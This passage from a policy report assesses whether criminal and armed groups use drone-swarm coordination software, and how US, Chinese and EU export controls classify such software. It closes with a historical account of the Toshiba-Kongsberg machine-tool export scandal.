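Nearly everything public about how the drones flew comes from Russian officials, whose accounts differ. A general showed maps of pre-programmed routes that the ministry said it had downloaded from captured drones. *#PutinAtWar*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, notes that he gave no concrete evidence. The ministry first said, according to RFE/RL, that Russian forces had overpowered some drones' radio signals and taken control of them, which suggests that those drones accepted radio commands. In October a deputy defence minister,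 Alexander Fomin, spoke of a "coordinated group" that switched to manual control when it met Russian interference, according to DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018).

Even if all these accounts are true, the attack would still be parallel use, with 13 drones flying pre-set routes and people taking over some of them. None of the officials described drones responding to one another. Fomin was accusing the United States of directing the attack, so by "coordinated" he meant directed from outside. The Pentagon had already denied helping, and DFRLab points out that all the parts were for sale online.

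Drones attacked Hmeimim again in February 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian airbase in Syria targeted in drone strike* (2025) reports that the drones' origin was unclear, although a pro-Russian blogger blamed the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. These details don't show how the attackers controlled the drones.

### The FBI official's account

In May 2018 Joe Mazel, who headed the FBI's operational technology law unit, told a conference in Denver that a gang had used small drones against a hostage-rescue team the previous winter. The drones made fast, low passes at the team's observation post outside a large US city, and the agents lost sight of their target. Defense One's *A Criminal Gang Used a Drone Swarm* (2018) calls the drones a swarm in its headline.

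Mazel's words suggest parallel use. He said the gang "had people fly their own drones" and shared the video with other members, but his account does not mention the drones exchanging information. He did not say how many drones the gang used and withheld the place and date, so outsiders cannot check the story. The Register put "swarm" in quotation marks in its headline, *Drone 'swarm' buzzed off FBI surveillance bods, says tech bloke* (2018), which seems appropriately cautious for a single official's talk.

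### Colombia

Colombia has the most detailed recent figures. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives counts of armed drone attacks from the defence ministry and from ACLED, which records conflict events worldwide.

| Year | ACLED | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

The ministry's figures cover what it calls effective attacks on the security forces. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), also gives 119 officially reported incidents for 2024, nearly twice the ministry's 61, so the totals depend heavily on what counts as an attack. But the rise in attacks is far too large for differences in definition to explain.

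Drone attacks in Colombia continued in 2026. A June update from the UN (2026) counts 121 attacks from January to May that killed 21 people and wounded 145. The monthly number rose from 13 to 32. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) puts the total at 318 by 1 October, or one every 20 hours. According to ABC News' *Drone attack kills a soldier in northern Colombia* (2026), ACLED recorded 95 rebel drone attacks on soldiers and police in the first 100 days of President Abelardo de la Espriella's government, 75 percent more than in the previous 100 days.

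Colombia also has the strongest candidates for attacks by a coordinated group of drones. The UN update lists two "swarm attacks", which it defines as the use of interconnected drones with sensors, controlled by a single command centre. An attack that met this definition could well involve coordination software. One of the two, on 12 April in Jamundí, wounded two soldiers, but the update describes it only as the simultaneous use of at least 15 drones and gives no evidence that they were interconnected. To the soldiers below, 15 drones flown by separate pilots under one commander would look much the same.

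Labels for the same attack vary widely. METIS's event database lists the attack as a cluster-bomb event, apparently because its source described a "cluster of 15 drones" (*Cluster Bomb / Submunition event in Colombia on Sun 12th April 2026*, 2026). Even if both attacks on the UN's list were true swarms, they would make up less than 2 percent of the 121.

A larger attack followed in September, when drones killed three soldiers at a garrison in the Catatumbo region. The authorities blamed the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group. A military source told the news agency AFP that the attackers used at least 20 drones, according to Counter-IED Report's *Colombia*. Again, public information includes the number of drones but not how the attackers controlled them.

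The more technical descriptions suggest ordinary piloting. UNMAS describes the armed groups' drones as small, mostly commercial models that are "mainly remote operated", and mentions autonomy only as a concern for the future. The commander of Colombia's armed forces said the drones his troops faced included some that drop grenades and some guided by wire (*Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*, a June report from Latin America Reports). The wire connects a drone to its operator, not to other drones.

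### Mexico, Brazil and the prisons

ACLED has recorded about 670 events involving armed drones in Latin America since 2018. At least 480 of them, more than 72 percent, took place between January 2025 and 21 August 2026. These figures come from Amaya's CNN report, *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*. More than half of the affected municipalities are in Colombia.

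Mexico's navy and defence ministry told CNN that they were seizing more drones than a year earlier, but the report gives no totals. Most accounts come from Sinaloa and Michoacán, where criminal groups use drones to fight rivals and hold territory. Near the US border, the groups mainly use drones to keep watch. A US border official said in 2018 that drones had effectively replaced human scouts on hilltops. A single drone doing one lookout's job needs no coordination software. In September 2026, near the Texas border, US forces shot down three drones that they linked to cartels, though Mexican officials have played down drone trafficking there.

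Brazilian gangs were smuggling goods into prisons by drone as early as 2014, and have since used drones to watch police and drop explosives. Video from a raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025 showed a bomb falling towards the security forces. Ecuador's interior minister said in April 2026 that nearly 600 drones linked to organised crime had tried to reach one prison since its construction began in June 2024, according to Diálogo Américas' *Low-Cost Drones*. That is a little under one a day. None of these reports describes the drones working together, and smugglers would gain little from coordinating them, since each delivery is a separate trip.

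Traffickers have also tried to operate vehicles without a crew on board. In July 2025, Colombia's navy seized a semi-submersible smuggling boat designed for remote piloting, the first of its kind it had intercepted, according to War on the Rocks. Piloting the boat remotely is safer than sending a crew to sea, but it still requires a human pilot.

This wider coverage also uses the word "swarm". InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime, describes coordinated "swarm" attacks by the ELN in Catatumbo, and Amaya quotes the phrase without any technical detail. Small Wars Journal more cautiously lists "drone swarms (or at least the concept of them)" among the region's criminal threats.

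### Forecasts and sceptics

In 2018 Rassler expected other groups to copy the Islamic State, vary their tactics and targets, and use several drones at a time. All of this has happened, but without any documented use of coordination software. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that developments in Ukraine keep lowering the barriers to using drones in greater numbers, faster and at longer range. An extremist group could do all of that without coordination software too, by using more pilots and better drones.

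*Illicit Innovation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that widespread criminal use of drones was a matter of "when," not "if". It judges that Latin American countries face less sophisticated drone threats than the Ukrainian attack that destroyed Russian bombers on the ground. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) presents Mexican cartels as already adapting lessons from Ukraine. Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime told CNN that criminal groups were learning from tactics used there, but not necessarily importing military hardware.

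Sceptics have mostly doubted the scale of the harm. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack*, also from 2018, called the threat limited because explosives were hard to get or make, though it expected attacks to become more common. That obstacle was smaller in Colombia, where armed groups had recruited former fighters who already had experience with explosives. The Cipher Brief advised officials not to exaggerate the threat but to stay alert to rare, severe attacks. Neither argument is about coordination software, but Stratfor's implies that software was not what held these groups back, and nothing since then suggests otherwise.

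### Unnecessary, or merely late?

Perhaps these groups have no use for coordination software. The software is worth the effort when a job can be split among many vehicles or when trained people are scarce, but most criminal jobs need only one drone for a short time. Pilots are also easy to find. UNMAS reports that Colombian groups train operators on basic models. Even with Swarmer's software, an operation needs about one person per drone, which a gang can match without the software by giving each drone its own pilot.

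The other explanation is that adoption lags. Armed forces have only recently begun to use coordinated groups of robots in combat, and criminals and armed groups may follow once the technology is cheaper and better known. UNMAS cites reports that members of Mexican and Colombian criminal organisations joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training.

Past lags are a poor guide to how long this one might last. The Islamic State went from its first deadly drone to dozens of attacks a month in about half a year. In Colombia, the army reported the first drones carrying explosives in 2019, but attacks became frequent only in 2024. Swarmer counts its combat missions from April 2024, so a five-year lag like Colombia's would last until 2029. Unless the lag explanation includes a date by which criminals or armed groups should be using this software, no number of years without such use can disprove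 it.

The algorithms are public, so if these groups lag behind, the cause is probably the integration work. That work took Northrop Grumman's engineers four years, although a handful of drones would need much less. The lag could therefore end abruptly if someone sold or leaked a finished product that an ordinary pilot could use.

The two explanations predict different things:

| What to look for | If coordination is unnecessary | If adoption lags |
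|---|---|---|
| Drones per attack | Grows only as fast as the number of pilots | Grows faster than the number of pilots |
| Hiring and purchases | More pilots and better single drones | Programmers and ready-made coordination software |
| Recovered drones | No sign of messages between drones | Shared code and logs of such messages |
| After a drone is lost | The others carry on with their own tasks | Another drone takes over its task |

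A rise in the number of attacks fits both explanations. Group size is more useful for telling them apart, and it has grown slowly. The largest groups in these accounts were 12 drones in 2017, 13 in 2018 (split between two bases), 15 in April 2026 and 20 in September 2026. Over the same period, Colombia went from almost no attacks to several a week. Wire guidance also fits the first explanation better, because it improves the connection between a pilot and a single drone. For smuggling and keeping watch, coordination may never be worth the effort.

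Colombia's two largest drone attacks on military bases came within five months of each other. A group that wants to send 20 or 30 drones together may eventually run short of good pilots. UNMAS says armed groups in Colombia already recruit or hire technicians who can modify drones, so some groups may have people who can integrate coordination software.

None of the reports on the attacks in Jamundí and Catatumbo gives the number of pilots, which would be the most revealing figure. Investigators could get it from captured operators, and they could check any drones recovered from the two sites for evidence that the drones had been exchanging messages. Colombian authorities sometimes recover armed drones intact, as they did near Bogotá's main airport in May 2026.

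## What export law says about coordination software

Exporters of finished coordination software must first work out whether a sale needs a licence. Under American law, the answer depends largely on what the drones can do as a group. In China, it depends on which drones the software is for and, for radio equipment, on how many aircraft one station can control. The European Union's control list has no entry for coordination, so the answer there usually depends on the drone.

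### Swarming on the US Munitions List

The State Department administers the US Munitions List, and exporters need its approval to send listed items to almost any country. Paragraph (h)(12) of Category VIII, the aircraft category, covers drones' flight control and vehicle management systems "with swarming capability". The July 2026 text on eCFR defines this as the drones' ability to keep clear of one another and fly in formation "without human input", and to adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". Armed drones can instead meet the definition by coordinating their targeting.

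An earlier version of the rule covered drones that interact to avoid collisions and "stay together". When a company asked for an exception for commercial collision avoidance, the department replied in the Federal Register (2016) that nobody had shown it a commercial control system that let several drones both avoid collisions and stay together. Within two years, companies told officials they were developing such systems.

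The Department of State then rewrote the entry. Its *Regulatory Reform Revisions to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2018) maintained that swarming is a military capability but accepted that the wording could be more precise. It stated that swarming "is not simply the ability to avoid collisions, maintain formation, and work cooperatively" but also requires real-time adaptation or the delivery of munitions. The new wording is still in place. The revisions that took effect in September 2025 changed other parts of Category VIII, and the two rules the department issued in September 2026 concern underwater vehicles and its policy on refusing licences, according to CM Trade Law.

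The 2018 wording excludes a typical light show, whose drones follow fixed paths and don't adapt. It is much less clear about civilian groups that do adapt, and the entry doesn't define "operational/threat". If "operational" changes include a gust of wind, a blocked route or a failed drone, then a flood survey that reassigns work in flight could meet that part of the test. If the phrase refers only to military conditions, far fewer systems qualify. Vásárhelyi and colleagues' 30 drones avoided one another, flew as a group and reacted to their neighbours without a ground station. An American company exporting a similar control system would have good reason to ask the department for a ruling.

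"Without human input" is also open to interpretation. Swarmer says a person authorises every attack, but its drones then coordinate the timing among themselves. A comparable American system would probably still meet this condition, because the drones interact without human input even if the mission requires it.

Paragraph (h)(12) applies based on what a system can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by showing that the system was meant for crop surveys. Many neighbouring entries, by contrast, apply only to items "specially designed" for certain aircraft, and that term has exceptions. Records from the time of development can help to take a part off the list (Federal Register, 2025).

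In other ways the entry is narrow. It covers control systems for aircraft, and a ground-based program that only assigns jobs to drones may be neither a flight control system nor a vehicle management system. The entry also leaves out ground robots. The department confirmed in 2025 that it judges vehicles popularly called robots by the same criteria as other ground vehicles. These include armour, military mission systems and kits for driverless operation, but not coordination. In the OFFSET test, 90 of the 174 vehicles under one operator were on the ground, and the swarming entry would not have applied to their control systems however closely the vehicles worked together.

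Some listed aircraft parts move to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules once a manufacturer installs them in certain military aircraft, but swarming systems covered by the entry do not. Another paragraph lists drones specially designed to incorporate a munitions item, so a civilian drone designed around a listed swarming controller could become a munitions item too.

The list controls software as technical data. In 2016 the department dropped a proposed paragraph on software after a commenter pointed out that the list already covered algorithms and software in this way. Exporting code "directly related" to a listed swarming system therefore needs approval even if no aircraft leaves the country. Helping a foreign customer develop or use the system also needs approval, because it counts as a defence service.

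In the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), officials defend broad descriptions by arguing that a list of individual products would become incomplete as soon as someone renamed or slightly modified one. This argument is strong for software, which is easy to rename and modify. Officials keep most items on the list based on whether they provide a critical military or intelligence advantage, so an item with some civilian use can remain on it.

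The department has used measurable limits elsewhere. In 2025 it listed untethered underwater vessels above 3,000 pounds that could operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Officials gave a reason for each number. They chose 24 hours, for example, because the information used to task such a vessel for military purposes typically stays current for that long. Commenters objected that ocean researchers and the oil and gas industry use these vessels. The department kept the entry but exempted certain civilian uses of vessels up to 8,000 pounds, and about a year later it narrowed the entry. The numbers made the rule easier to apply, but they needed revising sooner than the swarming definition.

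### The Commerce Department's drone entry

The Commerce Department regulates exports of most civilian products. Its entry for non-military drones, 9A012, still does not mention coordination, but the endurance limits have changed since the January 2026 easing. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the important dividing line since 13 August 2026 has been three hours of flight. Drones that can fly for three hours or more remain under national security controls, which require a licence for most destinations. Drones with less endurance are generally subject only to anti-terrorism controls, so exporters can send them to most countries without a licence. The department also dropped its test of flight in gusts.

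Neither Steptoe's summary nor Fox's (2026), *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, mentions a minimum endurance for the less restricted group. The list may therefore now include the ten flood drones with 25-minute batteries, which the January version left out, although they would seldom need a licence.

Export controls on drone software depend on the drone it is designed for. Separate entries cover software for developing, producing and operating the listed drones, along with related technology. When Commerce relaxed the controls on drones with less than three hours' endurance, it also relaxed those on their software. A coordination program specially designed for a company's survey drone can therefore move into a stricter category if a bigger battery raises the drone's endurance to three hours or more.

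Export controls also depend on range. A drone that flies for four hours at 70 kilometres an hour can cover 280 kilometres. At 80 kilometres an hour it can cover 320, which takes it past the 300-kilometre limit for missile technology controls, although the extra speed doesn't affect how well the drones work together.

Fox reports that the department considered the existing controls ineffective because drones at the old limits were readily available worldwide. Endurance is also easy for an official to check on a data sheet, but it is a poor guide to coordination. A single mapping aircraft with a four-hour battery faces stricter controls than a closely coordinated group of quadcopters, unless the group meets the State Department's definition of swarming or has another controlled feature.

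Commerce has a stricter entry, 9A610, for military aircraft not on the Munitions List. Steptoe reports the department's guidance that a drone needs review under this entry if its maker added even one feature, however minor, for a military customer that civilian versions would not have. Read literally, this could include a menu of military map symbols. Officials gave reconnaissance, surveillance and combat support as examples of military uses but declined to list all the qualifying capabilities. The broad test makes it harder to pass off a military drone as a civilian one with minor changes, but it also means that a small request from an army can change the legal status of a largely civilian product.

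### The 2018 notice on emerging technologies

The Commerce Department considered controlling swarming more directly. The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 required the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. That November, the department published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a notice inviting public comment on 14 broad fields. Its examples under robotics included "swarming technology", along with micro-drones, self-assembling robots and smart dust.

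In the notice, the government asked how it should define these technologies and decide which ones mattered, but it imposed no controls. Under the Act, officials also had to consider whether other countries were developing a technology, whether controls would limit its spread, and how controls would affect American research. Published swarming algorithms are poor candidates for control on all three counts, although a tested military product might be a better one.

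Commerce later controlled some emerging technologies individually, but swarming is not a criterion in its drone entry, either in the January 2026 Federal Register text or in the August rule.

The State Department had narrowed its own swarming entry about six weeks before the notice appeared. Under the two departments' rules, cooperation does not trigger a licence requirement for drones that do not adapt in the way the Munitions List requires, though their range, sensors or buyer may.

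### Buyers, uses and published code

End-use controls fill part of the gap. The August 2026 rule added the less restricted drones and their software to a list of items that need a licence for military users or uses in certain countries, including China. A survey company can therefore buy a two-hour drone and its coordination software under easier terms than an army can. The licence requirement applies only if the seller knows or has reason to know about the military use, or if Commerce has given notice that a licence is needed.

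For China, this military end-use rule applies only to items on that list. Ordinary software for managing warehouse robots is not on it, so an American company could in principle sell such software to a Chinese military depot without triggering the rule. Other restrictions might still block the sale, for example if the buyer is on a list of restricted organisations.

These controls largely do not cover published code. Commerce treats software as published when its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. Such software is generally not subject to the department's export rules, including its end-use controls on items. A foreign army can therefore download a public task-allocation program from an American repository without an export licence.

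The Commerce Department restricts some support that Americans give to foreign military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, even when the support involves no controlled item. The Munitions List has its own, narrower test for information in the public domain, and publishing military software on the list without approval could itself break the rules. Most legal disputes about how far governments can restrict published code concern cryptography.

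### China's Announcement No. 49

China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), issued Announcement No. 49 with the customs administration and the military's equipment development department. The rules have been in force since 18 November 2026. They cover coordination in more places than the American drone entry does.

Like the American rule, the announcement sets a threshold at three hours' endurance. Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more need a licence. Those that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours are on the list only if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of at least 46.3 kilometres an hour. Their exporters can use a simpler procedure, in which they register the details before each shipment and receive an export certificate.

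Several other entries bear on coordination:

| Entry | What needs a licence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7A103.b | Autopilots specially designed for drones | None on performance |
| 9A012.e | Radio equipment specially designed for the listed drones | At least 1 watt of radiated power from the aircraft, or one station controlling more than ten aircraft |
| 9D901 | Software specially designed to develop, produce or use listed drones | Depends on the drone |
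| 9E901 | Flight-control technology for listed drones, including "cluster control" | Depends on the drone |
| 9E904 | Technology for people and land robots to share control where communications are poor | Five performance thresholds |

The ten-aircraft limit already appeared in Announcement No. 27 of 2023, although the alternative criterion there was a transmission distance of more than 50 kilometres rather than radiated power. The 2023 announcement covered engines, sensors, lasers, radios and equipment for stopping drones, but it had no entry for autopilots, software or cluster control. A 2024 revision dealt mainly with sensors and consumer drones, and prohibited exports of unlisted civilian drones that the seller knew or should have known were for military purposes. At the end of 2024 the ministry merged its dual-use controls into one list, so some of the additions since 2023 may predate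 Announcement No. 49.

A limit of ten aircraft is easy to check but is a poor measure of coordination. A station that sends 11 drones on unrelated routes exceeds it, while one that runs a tightly coordinated group of ten does not. Swarmer's usual group of three would be far below the limit. A light show with hundreds of drones would be far above it, but the entry applies only to equipment for listed drones, so the show's radios would not need a licence under it if none of the drones could fly for 30 minutes. A software update could also take a station over the limit without any change to its hardware.

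The autopilot entry is broader. A drone with 25 minutes' endurance may not be on the list, but an autopilot specially designed for it needs a licence when sold separately. That could affect companies that sell inexpensive flight controllers to hobbyists and universities, as well as those that supply armed forces.

Entry 9D901 probably matters most for coordination because it includes software for using listed drones. A mission planner or fleet manager specially designed for such a drone could be covered even if it never runs on the aircraft, but a general planner that works with any robot probably would not be. The announcement does not specify how much adaptation makes software "specially designed", and it has no exemption of its own for published code.

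The technology entry is similarly limited, covering single-aircraft and cluster control only for developing, producing or using the listed drones. It gives no minimum group size and does not define cluster control, so it could apply equally to a central planner and a decentralised flock. This avoids the difficulty of defining a swarm but leaves much to officials' judgement.

The simplified procedure covers drones with less than three hours' endurance but does not mention their software. A company might therefore be able to ship a two-hour drone after registering the details, yet need an ordinary licence to send a customer a separate coordination program for it. Exporters with good compliance systems and established customers can apply for a general licence, which may reduce this problem. American rules relax the controls on the drone and its software together.

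Export controls are also easier to enforce on equipment than on software. Exporters must tell customs about any product that comes close to a limit, even if it needs no licence, and officers can hold the shipment while they check it. Customs officers do not inspect software sent by e-mail.

### Performance tests for shared control

Entry 9E904 has the most precise definition. It covers technology that lets people and robots share control of unmanned land vehicles in difficult terrain with weak communications. The technology must meet all five thresholds:

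| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Semantic compression of images | At least 75 percent |
| Time to reconstruct one image | At most 150 milliseconds |
| Task chains that the robot's own computer interprets correctly | At least 70 percent |
| Response to natural language | At most 1 second |
| Success at tasks in unknown environments | At least 95 percent |

This is close to what the Pentagon wants from its orchestrator challenge, except that one land robot is enough and the entry does not require robots to coordinate with one another. The entry covers only technology that meets every threshold, so a system that handled every task perfectly but took 1.1 seconds to answer would fall outside it.

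The results also depend on the test. A robot may succeed at 95 percent of deliveries across a field but far fewer in a collapsed building, and the announcement does not specify the terrain, the tasks or the number of trials. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 90 percent and its maker runs 20 trials. The chance of at least 19 successes, which would count as 95 percent, is

$$0.9^{20} + 20 \times 0.9^{19} \times 0.1 \approx 0.39$$

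The robot would appear to meet the threshold in about two tests out of five, even though its true rate is below the threshold. A robot whose true rate is exactly 95 percent would fall short in about one test in four. A standard test with more trials would make the entry easier to apply consistently.

Thresholds of this kind can also become outdated. Endurance limits become too strict as ordinary drones improve, and the one-second limit might too as language models get faster. More unusually, a new design could send text or a map instead of compressed images, and so fall outside the entry even though it might do the job better.

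### How Chinese officials defend the rules

In answers published by Xinhua (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the listed items have clear military as well as civilian uses and that some once-advanced drones are now consumer products. The ministry described regular revision as normal international practice and promised to approve applications that meet the rules.

*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the magazine editor Wang Yanan, who argues that clear technical limits help officials concentrate on riskier drones without holding up ordinary trade. Wang counts longer endurance, larger payloads and "higher operating capability" among the signs of risk. This is a reasonable defence of having thresholds and applies well to endurance, but it does not explain why a radio should become sensitive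 once it can control more than ten aircraft.

### Wassenaar and the European Union

Each state in the Wassenaar Arrangement applies the shared control lists through its own law. The United States and most EU countries take part, but China does not. The dual-use entry for drones has relied on endurance and performance in gusts. The lists also have related entries for software and technology, but no separate entry for coordination. The American endurance limits of 30 minutes and one hour came from this common approach, so the August 2026 rule moved the United States away from it.

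Regulation 2021/821 turns the Wassenaar dual-use list into EU law and treats sending software abroad electronically as an export. The list covers software specially designed or modified to operate listed drones, which could include a coordination program for a long-endurance survey aircraft. A general program for dividing tasks among robots is not on the list.

The EU list also excludes software in the public domain, which it defines as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction, so code can qualify even if its licence requires users to credit the author.

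Article 4 of the regulation is a catch-all that can, among other cases, require a licence for an unlisted item if the destination is under an arms embargo and the item is for a military end use. The regulation defines military end use fairly narrowly, chiefly as building the item into military equipment or using it to develop or produce such equipment. Software that coordinates an embargoed army's drones would probably qualify, but software that coordinates robots carrying blankets in the same army's warehouse might not. If the army is not under an embargo, this part of Article 4 does not apply.

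Member states can add their own controls for reasons of public security or human rights, and other member states can require a licence based on those national lists. One country could therefore control coordination software before the others agreed to. The common list gives companies more certainty, but it changes slowly because the Wassenaar states decide by consensus.

Wassenaar lists military software separately, on its munitions list. The list covers software specially designed for military command and control, and software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. A civilian coordination program modified for an army could fit either description, whether or not it creates a swarm. EU countries license exports of military software under national law, using a common military list.

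### One program in four forms

Suppose a company writes a program that takes a list of jobs and the position and battery level of each robot, then assigns every job by auction. The core code is a few hundred lines long and works for any vehicle. The likely classification depends on how the company distributes it:

| Form | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Outside Commerce's rules if published without restrictions | Outside the dual-use list | Outside Announcement No. 49 if not specially designed for listed drones |
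| Warehouse product | No specific entry, but end-use rules and sanctions may apply | No specific entry, but Article 4 may apply | No entry in Announcement No. 49, but end-use rules may apply |
| Part of a four-hour survey drone | National security controls on drone software, or the Munitions List if the drones swarm | Controls on software for listed drones | 9D901, and possibly 9E901 |
| Version adapted for an armed force | Munitions List if it creates a listed swarming system; otherwise probably Commerce's military entries | National military controls | 9D901 if specially designed for listed drones; military export rules may also apply |

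The public version is the easiest case, but publishing it does not exempt any module the company withholds, such as one that reassigns jobs after a drone fails.

The warehouse version may be more useful to a foreign army than the public code because it comes with tested interfaces, documentation and support, but the export lists treat it much like other business software. A general entry for multi-robot coordination would cover this software, but it would also place hospital delivery robots and automated warehouses under export control.

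Whether the drone entries cover the survey drone's software depends largely on what "specially designed" means. If the company wrote the auction program for use with any robot and included a copy with the drone, the entries might not cover it. The code that connects the program to the drone's batteries, cameras and autopilot is more likely to count as specially designed. The company would need to keep records of why it wrote each part. In the United States, it would also have to check the swarming entry, which does not exempt software written for a civilian purpose.

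The adapted version is the hardest case because the change may be small. An army might ask only for a different map format, which would add little military capability but could still bring the program under Commerce's broad test for military features. If the company instead makes the drones avoid one another, fly in formation and respond to changing conditions without human input, the complete system probably belongs on the Munitions List.

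The company might also send no new software, but have its engineers spend six months helping a foreign army connect the public version to armed drones. The army could have downloaded that version without a licence, but under American law the engineers' help would probably count as a defence service and need one.

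## The record of controls on machine tools and robots

Governments restricted exports of machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal into parts, decades before anyone proposed export licences for swarming technology. These controls are a useful comparison for coordination software because advanced machine tools also depend on software, expert installation and continuing support. The controls have also been in place long enough to show what happens when a determined buyer tries to evade them.

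### Axes, accuracy and special environments

A milling machine moves a cutting tool and a piece of metal relative to each other. Each independent direction of movement or rotation is an axis. Two axes working together can trace a curve on a flat surface. A ship's propeller blade twists along its length, so the tool has to tilt as it moves, which takes more axes. The number of axes a machine can coordinate at once is therefore a rough guide to the shapes it can cut, and an official can usually find it on a data sheet.

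During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Under its rules of 1982 and 1983, members could sell the bloc a controller, the unit that directs a machine's movements, only if it coordinated no more than two axes and did not use a programmable computer (Wicken, 1988, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*). Modern control lists also consider how precisely a machine positions its tool, because extra axes are of little use for making precise parts if each one is slightly off.

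The lists include controllers and software because much of a machine's capability comes from them. If only complete machines needed a licence, a company could ship a machine and its controller separately, or sell a two-axis machine and upgrade it later. One entry in the Japanese rules, which Japanese Law Translation publishes in English, covers certain machine tools to which a buyer could attach a controller with two or more contouring axes. The EU's dual-use list has an entry for software that enables a device to coordinate more than four axes at once. Export law already covers one type of coordination software, which coordinates the parts of a single machine rather than a group of robots.

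Controls on industrial robots are narrower than those on machine tools. The EU list does not cover an ordinary arm that welds car doors. The main entry covers robots specially designed for places with explosive munitions, high doses of radiation or altitudes above 30,000 metres. It also covers the controllers and gripping tools specially designed for those robots.

### Nine axes for Leningrad

In 1979 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of automatic milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. According to Wicken, the Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, and on equipment of a quality that neither company could legally sell them. Both companies agreed to supply it. Toshiba Machine supplied four machines,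 each two storeys high and able to cut propellers up to 11 metres across, for about $17 million. Kongsberg's contract was worth about $2 million.

A second sale followed in 1983. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what the exporters sold and how they described it:

| Goods | What the buyers received | What the exporters declared |
|---|---|---|
| Four large milling machines, 1981 | Nine axes | A two-axis model for a civilian power utility |
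| Controllers for those machines, 1981 | Nine axes | Equipment for the less capable model |
| Four more milling machines, 1983 | Five axes | Drilling machines |

The control system relied on exporters' declarations. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes CoCom as a voluntary arrangement with no treaty, about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Its members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, but each member handled its own licensing and enforcement. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences and Japan had 34 CoCom inspectors, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 staff. According to Wicken, no country's customs service could physically check exports, so officials checked the companies' papers. Japan's system rested largely on trust between government and industry, according to the National Academies.

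Wrubel reports that engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times in 18 months to install the nine-axis machines, and that Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. Despite these many chances to discover the fraud, Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. That December Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, wrote to CoCom about the deal, allegedly after Toshiba refused to pay for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues, not from his letter.

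Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 controllers to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most coordinated three axes, one more than the limit, but a few orders were for controllers that coordinated five or nine. Wicken gives several reasons for the exports. The division that made the controllers was close to bankruptcy, it specialised in the advanced equipment that the rules kept out of the Eastern market, and many European engineers saw those rules as protection for American industry.

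The penalties varied greatly. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and King's College London estimates that the ban lost the company more than $100 million in business. The Tokyo District Court fined the company only 2 million yen in 1988 and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

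The US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years, and Congress included a version of the measure in the 1988 trade act. Toshiba had a $2.3 billion share of the American electronics market, so it stood to lose far more than the sale had earned. But as Wrubel points out, such a threat has little effect on a company that does little business in the United States. The Reagan administration opposed the measure because it feared punishing allied companies would make their governments less willing to cooperate through CoCom.

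### How much quieter were the submarines?

The Pentagon blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines, which navies track by sound, much quieter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* reports that a secret US assessment found the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and put the cost of counteracting this at $25 billion to $30 billion. King's College London puts the alleged damage at $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate.

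The main problem with the Pentagon's case is timing. Kumagai told The Christian Science Monitor that the machines were not fully tested until autumn 1984. The first submarine of the new Akula class was in the water by mid-1984 at the latest. Some American politicians claimed that the machines had cut submarine noise to a twentieth, but Wicken cites an estimate from Norway's defence research institute that many small improvements had been halving it every three years. At that rate, noise would fall to a twentieth in

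$$3 \times \log_2 20 \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

so even a reduction that large would not require a sudden breakthrough.

It is also unclear which machines made submarine propellers. Kumagai said two of the nine-axis machines went to a shipyard that built only surface vessels, and believed the other two went to a nearby yard that built submarines. Wrubel reports that US officials came to think the five-axis machines made the submarine propellers. Toshiba said its workers had seen French propeller-milling machines already in the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, US officials replied that the submarines became silent only after Toshiba's machines arrived, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Akula's launch date.

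The case that the sale increased output is stronger. Norwegian experts, and apparently American ones, thought that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, though slowly. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) noted that one or two such machines could make enough propellers to matter without being copied, and that a navy can fit a new propeller to an existing submarine. The sale therefore probably helped quieten the older submarines faster, but it is unlikely to explain why the newest ones were quiet.

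### Machines that stop when someone moves them

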